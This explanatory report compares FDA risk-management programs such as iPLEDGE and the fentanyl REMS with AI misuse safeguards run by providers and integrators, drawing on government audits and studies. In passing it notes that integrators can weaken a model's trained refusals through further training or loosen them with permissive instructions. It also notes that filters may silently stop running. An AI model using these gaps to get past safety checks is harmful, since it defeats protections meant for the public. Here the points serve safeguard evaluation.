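# Evaluating AI safeguards that depend on downstream integrators

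## Safeguards designed by one company and carried out by others

A distributed risk control is a safety measure that one party designs and others, whom that party does not control, carry out. A drug manufacturer can require every patient to take a pregnancy test before treatment, but doctors order the tests and pharmacists dispense the capsules. An AI developer can supply a filter for dangerous requests, but another company may decide whether to switch it on. Whether such a control works depends partly on its design and partly on what thousands of doctors, pharmacies or software firms routinely do.

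Drug regulators have dealt with safeguards that one company designs and others carry out for longer than the AI field has. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can require a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS), a safety program that goes beyond the printed label. The AI counterpart is a misuse safeguard, a measure intended to stop people from using an AI system to cause harm.

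### What a REMS requires

Congress created the REMS in the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007. The resulting statute, *Risk evaluation and mitigation strategies* in the U.S. Code, lets FDA require a program when it finds one necessary to ensure that a drug's benefits outweigh its risks. FDA can do so when it approves the drug, or later if new safety information emerges. The company that holds the drug's approval, known as the sponsor, develops, runs and assesses the program, and FDA reviews and approves it, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA Lacks Comprehensive Data to Determine Whether Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies* (2013).

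A light REMS may add only a leaflet for patients or letters to doctors. The strictest requirements are the elements to assure safe use, or ETASU. FDA can impose them only on an effective drug with a risk so serious that the agency would otherwise refuse or withdraw approval. The statute lists six:

1. Prescribers have particular training or experience, or hold a special certification.
2. Pharmacies and others who dispense the drug hold a special certification.
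3. Patients receive the drug only in certain settings, such as hospitals.
4. Patients receive the drug only with documentation of safe-use conditions, such as a laboratory result.
5. Each patient undergoes certain monitoring.
6. Each patient enrolls in a registry.

A program can use one element or several. Lemtrada, a multiple sclerosis drug that can cause life-threatening reactions during infusion, is available only in hospitals and infusion centers, according to FDA's *Roles of Different Participants in REMS*. Many REMS require nothing of pharmacists beyond their normal work, according to the same page. By law, the elements FDA requires must be commensurate with the risk and must not unduly burden patients' access to the drug.

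How far the sponsor must police others is less clear. The U.S. Code provides for a system through which the sponsor can take "reasonable steps" to monitor and improve how health care workers carry out certain safeguards: pharmacy certification, restricted settings and documentation of safe use. Prescriber training is not on that list. IPMG's *iPLEDGE Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS)* (2023), a briefing for FDA's advisers from the makers of the acne drug isotretinoin, uses stronger language, stating that sponsors "must ensure" that health care providers, patients, pharmacies and wholesalers comply.

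The penalties that the HHS Office of Inspector General described fall on the sponsor. FDA can deem the drug misbranded, which bars it from interstate commerce, or fine the sponsor up to $250,000 per violation and up to $10 million for continued violations. The sponsor, in turn, can cut off the supply to a careless doctor or pharmacy.

The sponsor must also report on whether the program works. On the standard timetable, assessments are due by 18 months, by three years and in the seventh year, and each must address every goal of the program.

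### One isotretinoin prescription, step by step

Isotretinoin, first sold in 1982 as Accutane, treats severe nodular acne. Taking any amount during pregnancy, even for a short time, carries an extremely high risk of severe birth defects. Its REMS, called iPLEDGE, uses five of the six elements, all but the restricted setting. FDA's *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) for Isotretinoin Products* (2023), a briefing for the agency's outside advisers, describes iPLEDGE as its largest REMS, with more than 20,000 active prescribers, more than 50,000 active pharmacies and over 300,000 new patients a year. All the manufacturers share the program, and a contractor runs its computer system.

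FDA approved the latest version of the rules on February 9, 2026, according to its running page on the program, *iPLEDGE Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS)*. FDA moved their start from August 8 to November 15, 2026, to allow more time for testing the system (*Implementation for iPLEDGE REMS Modifications Delayed Until November*, 2026). The steps below follow the new rules for a patient who can get pregnant.

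Several parties have to register before any patient is involved. The manufacturers sign contracts with wholesalers, who agree to ship only to certified pharmacies, keep distribution records and submit to audits. Each pharmacy names a responsible pharmacist who enrolls the pharmacy, trains its staff and renews the enrollment every year. Under the iPLEDGE REMS's *Pharmacist Guide* (2023), that pharmacist also promises not to buy or borrow isotretinoin from another pharmacy, because such transfers would not be recorded. Doctors also enroll and renew every year.

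In the iPLEDGE REMS's *Prescriber Guide* (2026), the patient's part starts with an office visit. The doctor establishes whether the patient can get pregnant, explains the risks and reviews a first pregnancy test from a medical setting. If the result is negative, the doctor enrolls the patient on the iPLEDGE website. For the next month, the patient uses two forms of contraception or commits to abstinence. The patient then takes a second test in a medical setting, at least 30 days after the first. The doctor enters the result, confirms the counseling and records the patient's contraceptive methods. The patient separately answers questions about pregnancy prevention and also enters their contraceptive methods. If the two entries list different primary methods, the system withholds authorization.

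The patient now has seven days to collect the drug, counting the day of the blood or urine sample as day one. A patient who misses this window needs a new test. The pharmacist queries iPLEDGE through the website or an automated phone line. The system checks the doctor's certification, the patient's enrollment, the counseling, the negative test, the contraception entries, the patient's answers and the date. If everything is in order, it generates a risk management authorization, a unique number that the pharmacist must have before dispensing. The pharmacist can dispense at most a 30-day supply, with no refills. Each further month of treatment requires a new test, more counseling and questions, and a new authorization number. The patient takes two final tests, one on the day of the last dose and one 30 days later.

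This authorization number makes iPLEDGE enforceable. A pharmacy that dispenses without one can be deactivated for 90 days. The system also fails closed, meaning that a breakdown stops the drug from being dispensed. When the manufacturers moved to a new contractor's platform in December 2021, many users could not get into their accounts, and many patients had their treatment disrupted.

But the gate can check only what people type into it, so it cannot detect a false negative pregnancy test that gets past the doctor. Doctors may now accept home tests during treatment. The iPLEDGE REMS guide cites a small sample from one institution, where 15.7% of 89 patients using home tests during the COVID-19 emergency falsified their results. Some sent their doctors pictures of tests that they had found on the internet.

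### The AI chain: provider, integrator, user

The provider is the company that develops an AI model and offers it to others. An integrator is a company or person that builds an application on that model and offers it to users. A homework helper, a bank's customer service chat and a coding tool may all run on the same model.

An integrator can use the model in two ways. The integrator's software can send text to the provider's computers through an API (application programming interface) and receive the model's answer. Some providers also let integrators download the model's weights (the numbers that make up the finished model) and run the model on machines they choose.

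When a student types a question into the homework helper, which uses the model through an API, the integrator's software adds standing instructions, perhaps to stick to school subjects, and sends the whole text to the provider. The model produces an answer, which the application displays. The provider can see the text and which integrator's account sent it. Unless the integrator passes more along, the provider may not know who the student is, how old they are, or whether they tried something similar yesterday under another name. If the integrator runs the model from downloaded weights instead, the provider ordinarily sees none of this traffic.

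So it matters who runs each safeguard.

| Safeguard | Who runs it when the model sits behind an API | Who runs it with downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals trained into the model | Provider | Nobody has to run them, but the integrator can weaken them by further training |
| Monitoring of traffic across many applications | Provider | Nobody |
| Optional filters on requests and answers | Integrator switches them on and sets their strictness | Integrator installs and runs them |
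| Standing instructions to the model | Integrator | Integrator |
| Age or identity checks | Integrator | Integrator |
| Logs that link activity to a person, handling of abuse reports, bans on individual users | Integrator | Integrator |

The provider trains the model to decline certain requests, and every application on the API inherits this tendency. But refusals depend on the text the model receives, and a harmful request can look innocent without the user's history or identity. The provider can also monitor its traffic for suspicious patterns, but its surest response is to suspend the integrator's whole account, which cuts off the application's honest users too. Usually the integrator has to remove an individual abusive user, because it holds the sign-up details. The integrator's instructions can also make the model more restrictive, or make it more permissive by, for example, describing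 all users as security professionals.

The provider's role is roughly that of the sponsor in iPLEDGE, and the integrator does the work of both doctor and pharmacy, but the comparison is loose in places. A pharmacy needs a new authorization number each time it dispenses the drug, but an integrator typically gets an access key once and can then send requests for as long as the account stays open. No one has to confirm that the integrator ran its own checks on each request. If an integrator's filter crashes, the application may carry on without it unless the programmers wrote it to stop. Most isotretinoin patients also have their own reasons to avoid the harm, even if some cheat on the tests, whereas a person who sets out to misuse an AI system wants the safeguard to fail.

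### Coverage, fidelity and efficacy

Three quantities determine how much protection such a safeguard gives. Coverage is the share of use that passes through parties who have adopted it. Fidelity is how often an adopted safeguard runs as specified. Efficacy is the share of misuse attempts that it stops when it does run as specified. Multiplied together, they give the share of all attempts that the safeguard stops:

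share stopped = coverage × fidelity × efficacy

Suppose applications that account for 90% of all use have adopted a filter, the filter runs properly 80% of the time, and it catches 90% of misuse attempts when it does. Out of 1,000 attempts, 900 reach applications that have the filter. It runs on 720 of those and stops 648, or about 65% of all attempts (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9). The other 352 get through. Someone who had tested only the filter would expect 100 to get through.

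In this example, improving the filter would help less than making it run every time. A perfect filter would stop 720 attempts, because the rest never pass through it. The current filter, though imperfect, would stop 810 if it always ran.

The formula applies coverage and fidelity, which describe use in general, to misuse. This is correct when people with bad intentions use protected and unprotected applications in the same proportions as everyone else and encounter a working filter as often. If attackers search for the weakest application, the actual share of attempts stopped is lower than the product.

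When refusals are trained into a model behind an API, integrators don't have to do anything, so coverage is complete and fidelity is close to complete. An efficacy test therefore measures most of what determines how well the safeguard works, compared with about a third for a filter that integrators must switch on. Efficacy is also the easiest of the three for a provider to measure, because the provider can run its own test requests on its own computers. Measuring fidelity requires logs or inspections at the integrator, and with downloaded weights the provider may not even know who the integrators are.

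The same three quantities apply to isotretinoin. Coverage falls short when people get the drug outside the program. In *What Is the Best Approach to Reducing Birth Defects Associated with Isotretinoin?* (Abroms, Maibach and colleagues, 2006), a debate published soon after iPLEDGE began, Lorien Abroms and two co-authors noted that people could buy isotretinoin over the internet without a prescription. Fidelity falls short when a pharmacist dispenses without an authorization or a patient invents a test result. Steven Feldman, who wrote the other half of the debate, questioned efficacy. He pointed out that testing does not prevent pregnancy, and that catching an exposed pregnancy early does not undo the exposure. His objection has less force before treatment, when a positive test keeps the patient from starting the drug, but it is a serious one for the monthly tests that follow.

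### Counting steps and counting harm

A process measure counts whether people took the required steps, such as how many doctors completed the training or how many applications have the filter on. An outcome measure counts the harm or unsafe use that the program is meant to prevent. Process measures are usually cheaper and available sooner, but they can look excellent even when the program falls short of its goal.

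The programs that preceded iPLEDGE show how wide the gap can be between a safeguard's design and how it is carried out. From 1988 the manufacturer, Roche, called for a pregnancy test before treatment but could not enforce it. In a Roche-sponsored evaluation that Abroms and colleagues summarized, 99% of patients remembered the instruction to avoid pregnancy, yet 36% had started the drug without a test. The patients had volunteered for the survey and may have been more careful than most, so the real figure could have been higher. A later program asked doctors to put a yellow sticker on each prescription to certify that the patient qualified. About 92% of women recalled the sticker, but 34% of those at risk of pregnancy had not had the two pregnancy tests it was meant to certify.

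iPLEDGE replaced the sticker with the authorization number, and its process figures are far better. Over five reporting periods between 2017 and 2021, FDA counted only 0.6 to 2 confirmed cases of dispensing without authorization per 10,000 authorized prescriptions, although the registry still received 182 to 189 reports of pregnancy in each period. Those figures are compatible, because the number certifies a negative test and a set of declarations about contraception, and nobody can verify what happens at home over the following month.

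Outcome measures also have gaps. Participation in the pregnancy registry is voluntary, and in the last of those periods the manufacturers could not establish a cause for 95 of the 184 pregnancies. AI misuse is even harder to count. Somebody usually notices a pregnancy, but a person who got a chatbot's help with a fraud has every reason to hide it, and the integrator may have kept no logs that would reveal it.

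## Manufacturers' reports and knowledge surveys, as government auditors found them

FDA must review the REMS assessments that sponsors submit, but the law does not require it to assess every program itself. Most of the routine evidence on whether these programs work therefore comes from companies reporting on doctors, pharmacies and patients they do not control.

The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), FDA's parent department, has audited this arrangement twice. An audit published in 2013 covered the REMS program as a whole, and one published in 2020 followed two opioid programs year by year. In both, the inspector general found that FDA often could not tell whether a program was working.

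### What 49 assessments contained

FDA approved 199 REMS between March 2008 and the end of 2011. The HHS Office of Inspector General examined the 49 for which an assessment had come due and FDA had completed its review. The auditors compared each assessment with the list of information FDA had requested, read FDA's reviews and interviewed its staff. They recorded FDA's conclusions about whether the programs worked and did not make their own judgment.

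Of the 49 assessments, 23 lacked something FDA had asked for. One sponsor left out the number of pharmacies that had lost their authorization for breaking the rules. It also left out a comparison between the amount of drug shipped to health care providers and the amount patients had ordered. Both bear on fidelity, because the number of barred pharmacies shows how often someone caught serious rule-breaking, and a gap between shipments and orders can be a sign that the drug is reaching people outside the program.

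FDA's conclusions varied with the strictest component of each program:

| Strictest component | Met all goals | Did not meet all goals | FDA could not tell | FDA gave no verdict | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETASU | 1 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 19 |
| Communication plan (such as letters to doctors) | 2 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 19 |
| Medication guide (a leaflet for patients) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 11 |
| All programs | 7 | 21 | 17 | 4 | 49 |

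The ETASU row is the most worrying because FDA would keep these drugs off the market without the safeguards, yet it could confirm success for only one program in 19. Still, "met all goals" is a demanding standard, since a program fails it by missing a single goal.

The 21 failures are also limited evidence about injuries, because FDA most often faulted what people knew. Patients' awareness of the risks fell short in 14 of these programs and prescribers' awareness in 12. Meeting or missing an awareness goal does not show whether doctors ordered the right tests.

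Among the 17 programs that FDA could not judge, eight had assessments with too little information. In five, FDA doubted the quality of the survey, usually because the sample was small or the methods fell below its standards (two programs had both problems). FDA had not specified a sufficient sample size in its requests to sponsors. Three more assessments had come due too early to show anything, two of them only six months after the program's approval.

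Repeating the assessments did little to correct the deficiencies they found. The auditors could also review the previous assessment for 14 programs. In 11 of these programs, FDA had identified a total of 22 deficiencies that might weaken the program, such as patients not receiving the medication guide and health care providers not following the rules. FDA's reviewers found 19 of the 22 again in the next assessment.

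### Why the missing figures stayed missing

Part of the difficulty is that the clinic or pharmacy, rather than the sponsor, has the records of whether a doctor counseled a patient or a pharmacist checked a form. Sponsors and health care providers told FDA at a public meeting in 2010 that data on compliance by patients, pharmacies and distributors were hard to collect. According to the HHS Office of Inspector General, concerns about patient confidentiality and the lack of a standard format for assessments may have contributed to the gaps.

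The other part is legal. An approved REMS itself binds the sponsor. FDA's approval letter also contains an assessment plan, which lists what the sponsor should measure, such as the number of patients in a registry or how well they understand the risks. At the time of the 2013 audit, FDA could punish a sponsor for violating the REMS or for failing to meet the statute's own requirements for an assessment, but not for leaving out an item that appeared only in the assessment plan. The statute requires an assessment of how far the program is meeting its goals, but it does not list the figures a sponsor must supply as support.

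FDA made little use of its leverage. Its reviewers recommended telling the sponsor about the missing information for only six of the 23 incomplete assessments. Ten of the 49 assessments arrived three to 70 days late, and seven of the 19 for ETASU programs lacked the evaluation of those elements that the law then required. FDA could have penalized these breaches, but it had taken no enforcement action over an assessment since the program began.

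The available penalties may be too heavy for such offenses. In a later audit, *FDA's Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies* (2020), the HHS Office of Inspector General acknowledged that misbranding charges and civil penalties were not necessarily practical for simple violations and could reduce access for patients who need the drug. It recommended a more streamlined power to fine sponsors, for instance when they make no good-faith effort to hand over data they could easily obtain. An AI provider whose main sanction is to suspend an integrator's whole account has a similar problem, because few providers would want to do that over an incomplete report.

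FDA also fell behind on its own duties. The law required it to evaluate the ETASU of at least one drug each year, looking at safety, patients' access and the burden on the health system. By the end of 2011 it had evaluated only one of 32 programs, the one for isotretinoin. Even in that case, FDA and the manufacturers noted that they had no data on use of the drug before the program and could not separate the program's effect on use from other causes. FDA told the auditors that it had been busy building the REMS program, and that a REMS has to run for some time before anyone can evaluate it properly.

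FDA agreed with six of the seven recommendations in the 2013 audit but maintained that measuring the effect of a REMS would always be difficult. The seventh recommendation was that FDA ask Congress to make assessment plans enforceable. FDA said only that this deserved consideration if an opportunity to change the law arose.

### The fast-acting fentanyl program, assessment by assessment

The 2020 audit documents these problems in one program. The auditors read every assessment that manufacturers had submitted through 2017 for two groups of opioids, along with FDA's reviews, inspection reports and correspondence.

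One group is transmucosal immediate-release fentanyl (TIRF) drugs, which are lozenges, tablets, films and sprays that deliver fentanyl through the lining of the mouth or nose. They are 50 to 100 times as powerful as morphine, and FDA approved them for sudden flares of pain in cancer patients who already take opioids around the clock. They can slow breathing to a life-threatening degree in people who are not opioid-tolerant. A patient counts as opioid-tolerant after at least a week on 60 milligrams of oral morphine a day or the equivalent.

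FDA approved the TIRF REMS in 2011. Prescribers and pharmacists had to take training every two years and enroll, only certified pharmacies could dispense the drugs, and patients had to sign a form saying they understood the risks. The program had four goals under its general aim of reducing misuse, addiction and overdose:

- Doctors and pharmacists should provide the drugs only to appropriate patients, which included giving them only to opioid-tolerant ones.
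- Doctors should not switch patients inappropriately between TIRF products, whose doses are not interchangeable.
- Children and other people without a prescription should not come into contact with the drugs.
- Prescribers, pharmacists and patients should know the risks.

The manufacturers submitted complete assessments on time at six and 12 months, while they were still setting the program up. But FDA found the data in the 24-month assessment, submitted in December 2013, disorganized and often irrelevant. The manufacturers used a survey of whether doctors knew that certain switches were dangerous as evidence that doctors were not making them. Insurance claims would have been better evidence of what doctors did.

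The survey results were poor in any case. Only 59% of the prescribers (confidence interval 53.2% to 64.5%) and 47% of the pharmacists (41.2% to 52.8%) knew that the approved use was breakthrough cancer pain. FDA's reviewer could not tell whether the other prescribers were unaware of the approved use or knew it and disregarded it. More training might help those who were unaware but probably would not change a deliberate choice. FDA asked for additional survey questions and more detail on injuries.

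A year later, the manufacturers submitted reports of adverse events (harm to patients taking the drug) as evidence about opioid tolerance and switching, but such reports record neither. FDA responded with explicit instructions on how to analyze both.

The 48-month assessment, from December 2015, was the first in which the tolerance data seemed to measure what doctors were doing. The manufacturers' summary data suggested that 42% of patients were not opioid-tolerant when they first received a TIRF prescription. About 17% had switched from one TIRF regimen to another, and about a fifth of those had switched again, but the data did not show whether the switches were inappropriate.

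The same assessment covered 291 deaths associated with TIRF drugs. Only 3.9% were known to involve a use FDA had not approved, but in another 53.5% the reason for taking the drug was unknown, so the true share may have been as high as 57%. The remaining 42.6% occurred in patients taking the drug for cancer-related reasons. The survey gave firmer grounds for concern, because some prescribers said they used TIRF drugs to treat back pain, nerve pain and pain after surgery. They explained that other drugs had failed, or that TIRF drugs worked well and fast.

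In the 60-month assessment, submitted in December 2016, between 35% and 55% of patients were not opioid-tolerant, depending on the drug. Prescribers who had completed the program's training still got key questions wrong. For example, 23% thought patients could keep taking a TIRF drug after stopping their around-the-clock opioid, a mistake that, according to the training, increases the risk of death. FDA finished its review in December 2017 and concluded that the program had not met its overall goal.

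FDA had also analyzed 20 years of adverse event reports itself and found that rates of abuse, adjusted for the number of prescriptions, had risen after the program began. It later realized that these data were inflated, although according to the audit report this did not invalidate FDA's conclusions. The adverse event database also misses many events and cannot establish that the drug caused the ones it contains. The tolerance figures are therefore stronger evidence that the program was failing.

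In the terms used for AI safeguards, the TIRF program had nearly complete coverage on paper, because prescribers had to enroll and only certified pharmacies could dispense the drugs. But its fidelity was poor on the most important condition, that patients be opioid-tolerant. iPLEDGE requires a pregnancy test, and the TIRF program had no comparable requirement to document tolerance.

FDA announced one in March 2019, more than three years after it received the 42% figure. Under the revised goals, every outpatient prescription needs documentation that the patient is opioid-tolerant, hospital pharmacies must verify tolerance, and all outpatients enter a registry that tracks overdose, abuse and accidental exposure. FDA said it created the registry because the manufacturers' data were inadequate.

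The new goals no longer mention "appropriate patients" or inappropriate switching. FDA explained that the program was never necessarily meant to prevent unapproved uses, which are generally legal, and its advisers had concluded that switching was infrequent and needed no further study. The HHS Office of Inspector General worried that doctors might take the new wording to mean that unapproved uses were acceptable. It recommended using the registry to watch for unapproved uses and inappropriate switching, and FDA agreed.

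In May 2019 a federal jury convicted executives of Insys Therapeutics, one of the manufacturers in the program, in a scheme to bribe medical practitioners to prescribe its TIRF spray, Subsys, for unapproved uses. By then the REMS covered nine drugs from eight manufacturers, which submitted joint assessments. Pooling the data made a problem with one drug harder to see. Even after the 60-month review, FDA could not tell whether one product accounted for the unapproved use, and it had to ask for separate reports on each drug. A joint program spares doctors and pharmacies from learning nine sets of rules, but the average results can look tolerable even when one drug causes most of the harm.

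### How the long-acting opioid program changed its goal

The other program in the 2020 audit, which FDA approved in 2012, covered extended-release and long-acting opioids. These drugs are for severe pain that needs daily, around-the-clock treatment, and doctors prescribe them far more often than TIRF drugs. By 2017 the program included 67 products from 33 manufacturers.

Its original goal was to reduce addiction, unintentional overdose and death resulting from inappropriate prescribing, misuse and abuse, without cutting patients off from pain treatment. Its main tool was optional training for prescribers, which was much weaker than the goal called for. Manufacturers paid accredited education organizations to offer the courses, which were based on FDA's core messages.

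Most did not, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General:

| Assessment | Prescribers trained | Target | Share of target reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36-month | 37,512 | 80,000 | 47% |
| 48-month | 66,881 | 160,000 | 42% |
| 60-month | 88,316 | 192,000 | 46% |

The ultimate target was 320,000, the estimated number of people who had prescribed one of these drugs in a single year. By the 60-month assessment, the courses had reached about 28% of that number. The manufacturers said that many other opioid courses had become available and that prescribers could not tell which ones belonged to the REMS.

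The manufacturers' 36-month assessment, submitted in 2015, was the first with all the data needed to address the REMS's goal, and it showed declines in both adverse outcomes and prescribing. FDA found that both had been falling since before the program started, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have made the REMS appear responsible for a decline that was already under way.

With a baseline, FDA therefore avoided a wrong conclusion in this case, but it still could not isolate the effect of the courses. During the same years, states and federal agencies were changing prescribing standards and expanding databases that track each patient's prescriptions. For the TIRF program, FDA lacked even a baseline for inappropriate switching. It also told the auditors that no single reliable national database captures all adverse events and that the existing ones are not well linked.

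FDA's own delays made matters worse. It aimed to complete each review within six months so that manufacturers could correct their methods before the next annual assessment. It took more than a year to review the 36-month assessment, and did not ask for different data sources and new analyses until July 2016. Five weeks later, the manufacturers submitted their 48-month assessment, using much the same methods that FDA had just rejected. FDA was still reviewing that assessment when the 60-month one arrived in June 2017. It sent its comments on both together, two months late, so the manufacturers could not respond until the 72-month assessment.

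In September 2018 FDA gave the program, which now also included immediate-release opioids, a new goal of educating prescribers and other health care providers about treating and monitoring patients with pain. Training remained voluntary, although FDA's outside advisers had voted almost unanimously in 2016 to make it mandatory for prescribers of the long-acting opioids.

There is a reasonable case for the change, because nobody can hold manufacturers to a goal if no available data can show whether a program has met it. But the new goal is much less important. As the auditors pointed out, teaching prescribers does not necessarily reduce misuse and abuse. A program that had struggled to show fewer overdoses could now meet its goal by showing that people learned something from its courses.

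The auditors urged FDA to require the training, and FDA refused. It argued that a mandate would need a much larger restrictive system like the one for TIRF drugs, and that the added barriers could keep patients from getting pain treatment. The auditors acknowledged the burden but replied that prescribers are the gatekeepers for these drugs. They suggested less restrictive options, including more aggressive outreach by manufacturers and cooperation with states that do not yet require opioid education for a medical license.

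In November 2020, the assessment plan for the opioid courses still called for an evaluation of how they affected prescribers' behavior and patients' outcomes, but FDA and the manufacturers had not settled on how to do it. They had trouble defining good pain management and separating the effect of one course from other influences on prescribing. That month FDA announced a workshop on the courses, in a Federal Register notice printed directly before its *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy Assessment Summary for Web Posting* (2020). One question for the workshop was how large an effect anyone could reasonably expect from taking a course once.

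### What a knowledge survey can show

These assessments relied heavily on surveys. FDA asked for survey data on patients' or health care providers' knowledge in all 49 programs in the 2013 audit, and 40 sponsors supplied it. In a June 2012 white paper summarized by the HHS Office of Inspector General, FDA listed faults in some of the surveys. Some samples were too small or did not resemble the people who use or prescribe the drug, and some sponsors surveyed whoever was easiest to reach. There was also no objective standard for how much knowledge was enough, so readers could disagree about whether a score of 70% was a success.

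Better sampling would fix some of this, but even a perfect survey of knowledge would be weak evidence of behavior. A prescriber may know that TIRF drugs are for cancer pain and still give one to a patient with a bad back because nothing else has worked. Scott Gottlieb, then FDA commissioner, referred to a possible "disconnect between prescriber knowledge and prescriber behavior" when he announced the 2019 changes. The isotretinoin surveys from before iPLEDGE had already shown a similar gap among patients.

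Low scores on knowledge surveys are more informative than high ones. If trained prescribers cannot name a drug's approved use, the program has failed at an early step, and the later steps are unlikely to succeed. A perfect score shows only that the program passed that early step. Similarly, an integrator's staff could describe an AI provider's misuse policy perfectly while the filter in their application was switched off.

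FDA later advised sponsors to combine surveys with data on how people use the drug and with observational and epidemiological studies. Pink Sheet's *How Do You Know If A REMS Is Effective?* describes this advice, which appeared in draft guidance from January 2019. One advantage of prescription records, including Medicare's for TIRF drugs, is that they don't rely on people to report what they remember or intend.

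### What has changed since the audits

By April 2020, FDA had carried out four of the seven recommendations from 2013. The remaining three were to act on programs that miss their goals, to seek the power to enforce assessment plans, and to review assessments on time. On March 31, 2025, the HHS Office of Inspector General closed the last two as implemented. Its web page for the 2013 audit does not list the first.

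The HHS Office of Inspector General's web page for *FDA's Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies* shows that all four recommendations from 2020 are also closed. The office marked three as implemented: monitoring through the TIRF registry, a better review process, and seeking additional authority over manufacturers. In April 2024, it closed the fourth, on mandatory opioid training, as an "acceptable alternative," without describing the alternative.

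These labels don't show that FDA obtained new enforcement powers, because the recommendations required FDA only to *seek* them. FDA's *Summary of FY 2026 Legislative Proposals* includes a request to Congress for authority to act on fraudulent or unreliable data about medical products, but no proposal on REMS enforcement.

FDA has also lengthened its target time for reviews. At the time of the 2013 audit, it aimed to finish within 60 days when it was not discussing changes to the program with the sponsor. It missed that target for 28 of 29 assessments and took 73 days on average. FDA's *Review of Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) Assessment Reports* (2024) gives the current target as 180 days, which FDA can extend for complex data. A 73-day review would now be more than three months early. Pink Sheet's *REMS Assessment Review Goals, Resources On The Table For PDUFA VII* reported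 that FDA had also sought more resources for faster assessment work in negotiations over the fees that drug companies pay it.

Other parts of the 2024 procedure respond more directly to the audits. An analyst checks each assessment for missing information within 15 days, and FDA writes to the sponsor within 30 days if anything the assessment plan requires is absent. This should end the old practice of not telling many sponsors about gaps. If the sponsor still does not supply the information, FDA staff meet to "determine next steps," and the procedure sets no penalty. FDA also reviews the methods sponsors propose for assessments, and a companion procedure from FDA (2024) sets a 90-day goal for that review. This could catch a bad survey before the sponsor loses a year to it. In draft guidance, FDA (2024) asks sponsors to connect a program's design to its assessment from the start.

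Outsiders still have difficulty checking any of this. FDA has presented some of its reviews at public advisory meetings, but otherwise anyone who wants a sponsor's assessment or FDA's review of it generally has to file a Freedom of Information Act request. Researchers at Johns Hopkins did this for the long-acting opioid program and reviewed more than 9,700 pages, as National Review reported. They judged that the manufacturers had largely carried out the program as planned, but that after more than five years FDA could not say whether the program had reduced addiction, overdoses and deaths.

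In November 2020 FDA proposed posting a summary of each scheduled assessment online. The summary would include the main results, the sponsor's and FDA's conclusions on whether the program was meeting its goals, and any upcoming changes. For a program run by a single company, FDA would leave out the numbers of certified prescribers and enrolled patients, which it treats as confidential sales information, so readers would see the conclusions without the figures they need to work out coverage. For programs shared by several companies, the summary would include combined numbers.

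It is unclear whether FDA has posted any such summaries. Its 2024 review procedure ends with a letter to the sponsor and has no step for publication. *FDA officials discuss REMS transparency efforts* (Eglovitch, 2024), which covers an FDA official's conference talk in early 2024, reports a new online dashboard and guidance on the format of REMS documents. FDA's *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) Public Dashboard* lets users chart total and active programs from data files that were already public. FDA's *REMS News, Education, Meetings and Improvement Efforts* links to the 2013 audit but not to any assessment summaries.

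## A randomized trial and studies of prescription records

Researchers have also evaluated REMS without relying on sponsors' reports. One team ran a randomized trial of a single requirement, a form that patients sign. Others used insurance claims and medical records to compare prescribing or pregnancies before and after new rules took effect. This evidence is more independent than the sponsors' assessments but not always stronger, because some studies counted very few cases and others depended on records that leave out important facts.

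### A trial of the mifepristone agreement form

Mifepristone is taken with a second drug, misoprostol, to end an early pregnancy. Its REMS requires each patient to review and sign a Patient Agreement Form, which covers how to take the drugs, how well they work, their risks and when to seek medical care.

Daniel Grossman of the University of California, San Francisco, led a trial of this form at five clinical sites in five states. It enrolled 637 people between January and October 2025, according to the registry record reproduced by Syfrah (2026). All first received standard counseling and the drug's medication guide. The researchers then randomly assigned them to take a knowledge survey either before or after they received and signed the form. The survey had 12 items: four on when to seek care, three on effectiveness, two on taking the drugs, two on serious risks and one on side effects.

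The two groups were equally knowledgeable about medication abortion. The result appeared in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, and RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, summarized it in *Mifepristone study highlights need for more transparency, data collection*.

The test made it easy for the form to show a benefit. An answer counted as correct if it matched the form, and patients took the survey during the same visit, when anything they had learned from the form was still fresh. If the form did not raise scores under these conditions, it is unlikely to help much days later, when a patient at home has to decide whether her bleeding is dangerous.

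The trial was also large enough to detect a fairly small benefit. With about half of the participants in each group, the difference in average scores would have a margin of error of about 0.16 standard deviations, or about a third of one question if scores had a standard deviation of two points.

But the trial tested what the form adds to counseling and a medication guide, not what it would do alone. Patients may have learned nearly everything on the form before they saw it, so the result might be different in a practice that counsels patients less thoroughly. The form could also serve other purposes, such as prompting a hurried clinician to cover every topic or creating a record of consent, and a knowledge survey would not detect either. The trial also did not test the rest of the mifepristone REMS or measure whether patients came to harm.

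The researchers registered the trial in May 2026, seven months after the last participant's visit, so the registration doesn't show that they chose the main outcome before seeing the data. This is a modest concern, because a knowledge score is the obvious outcome for a trial of an information form.

Written information can still help patients. University of Pittsburgh's *Updated Drug Information Handout Outdoes FDA's Version* describes a trial that compared a one-page handout proposed by FDA with the researchers' own version, using mifepristone as the example. The researchers' version put numbers on the drug's risks and benefits, and patients found it more informative and felt better equipped to make decisions. So the null result for the agreement form probably reflects the effect of repeating information, and it does not show that patients ignore documents.

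AI integrators take a similar step when they accept a provider's usage policy. A provider could test in the same way whether integrators learn anything from that step that they had not already learned from the documentation.

### How an interrupted time series works

The TIRF program for fast-acting fentanyl began applying to nearly every outpatient prescriber in the same month, so researchers could not compare doctors inside the program with similar doctors outside it. They could compare prescribing before and after the program began, but they might then credit the program with a decline that was already under way, a mistake FDA avoided with the long-acting opioids.

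An interrupted time series deals with this problem by estimating the earlier trend and extending it. Researchers collect a measure at regular intervals, usually monthly, and fit a straight line to the months before the rule changed and another to the months after. In its simplest form, the model is:

prescribing rate = starting level + (old trend × months since the data began) + immediate change + (change in trend × months since the rule began)

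The last two terms apply only after the rule begins. Without them, the formula gives the counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without the rule. The estimated effect in any later month is the immediate change plus the product of the change in trend and the number of months since the rule began.

The method assumes that the old trend would have continued and that nothing else important happened at the same time. Researchers can partly check the second assumption with a control series, a similar measure that the rule should not have affected. They also have to adjust for seasons and for the similarity between neighboring months, which otherwise makes the estimates look more precise than they are.

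### What Medicare claims show about fast-acting fentanyl

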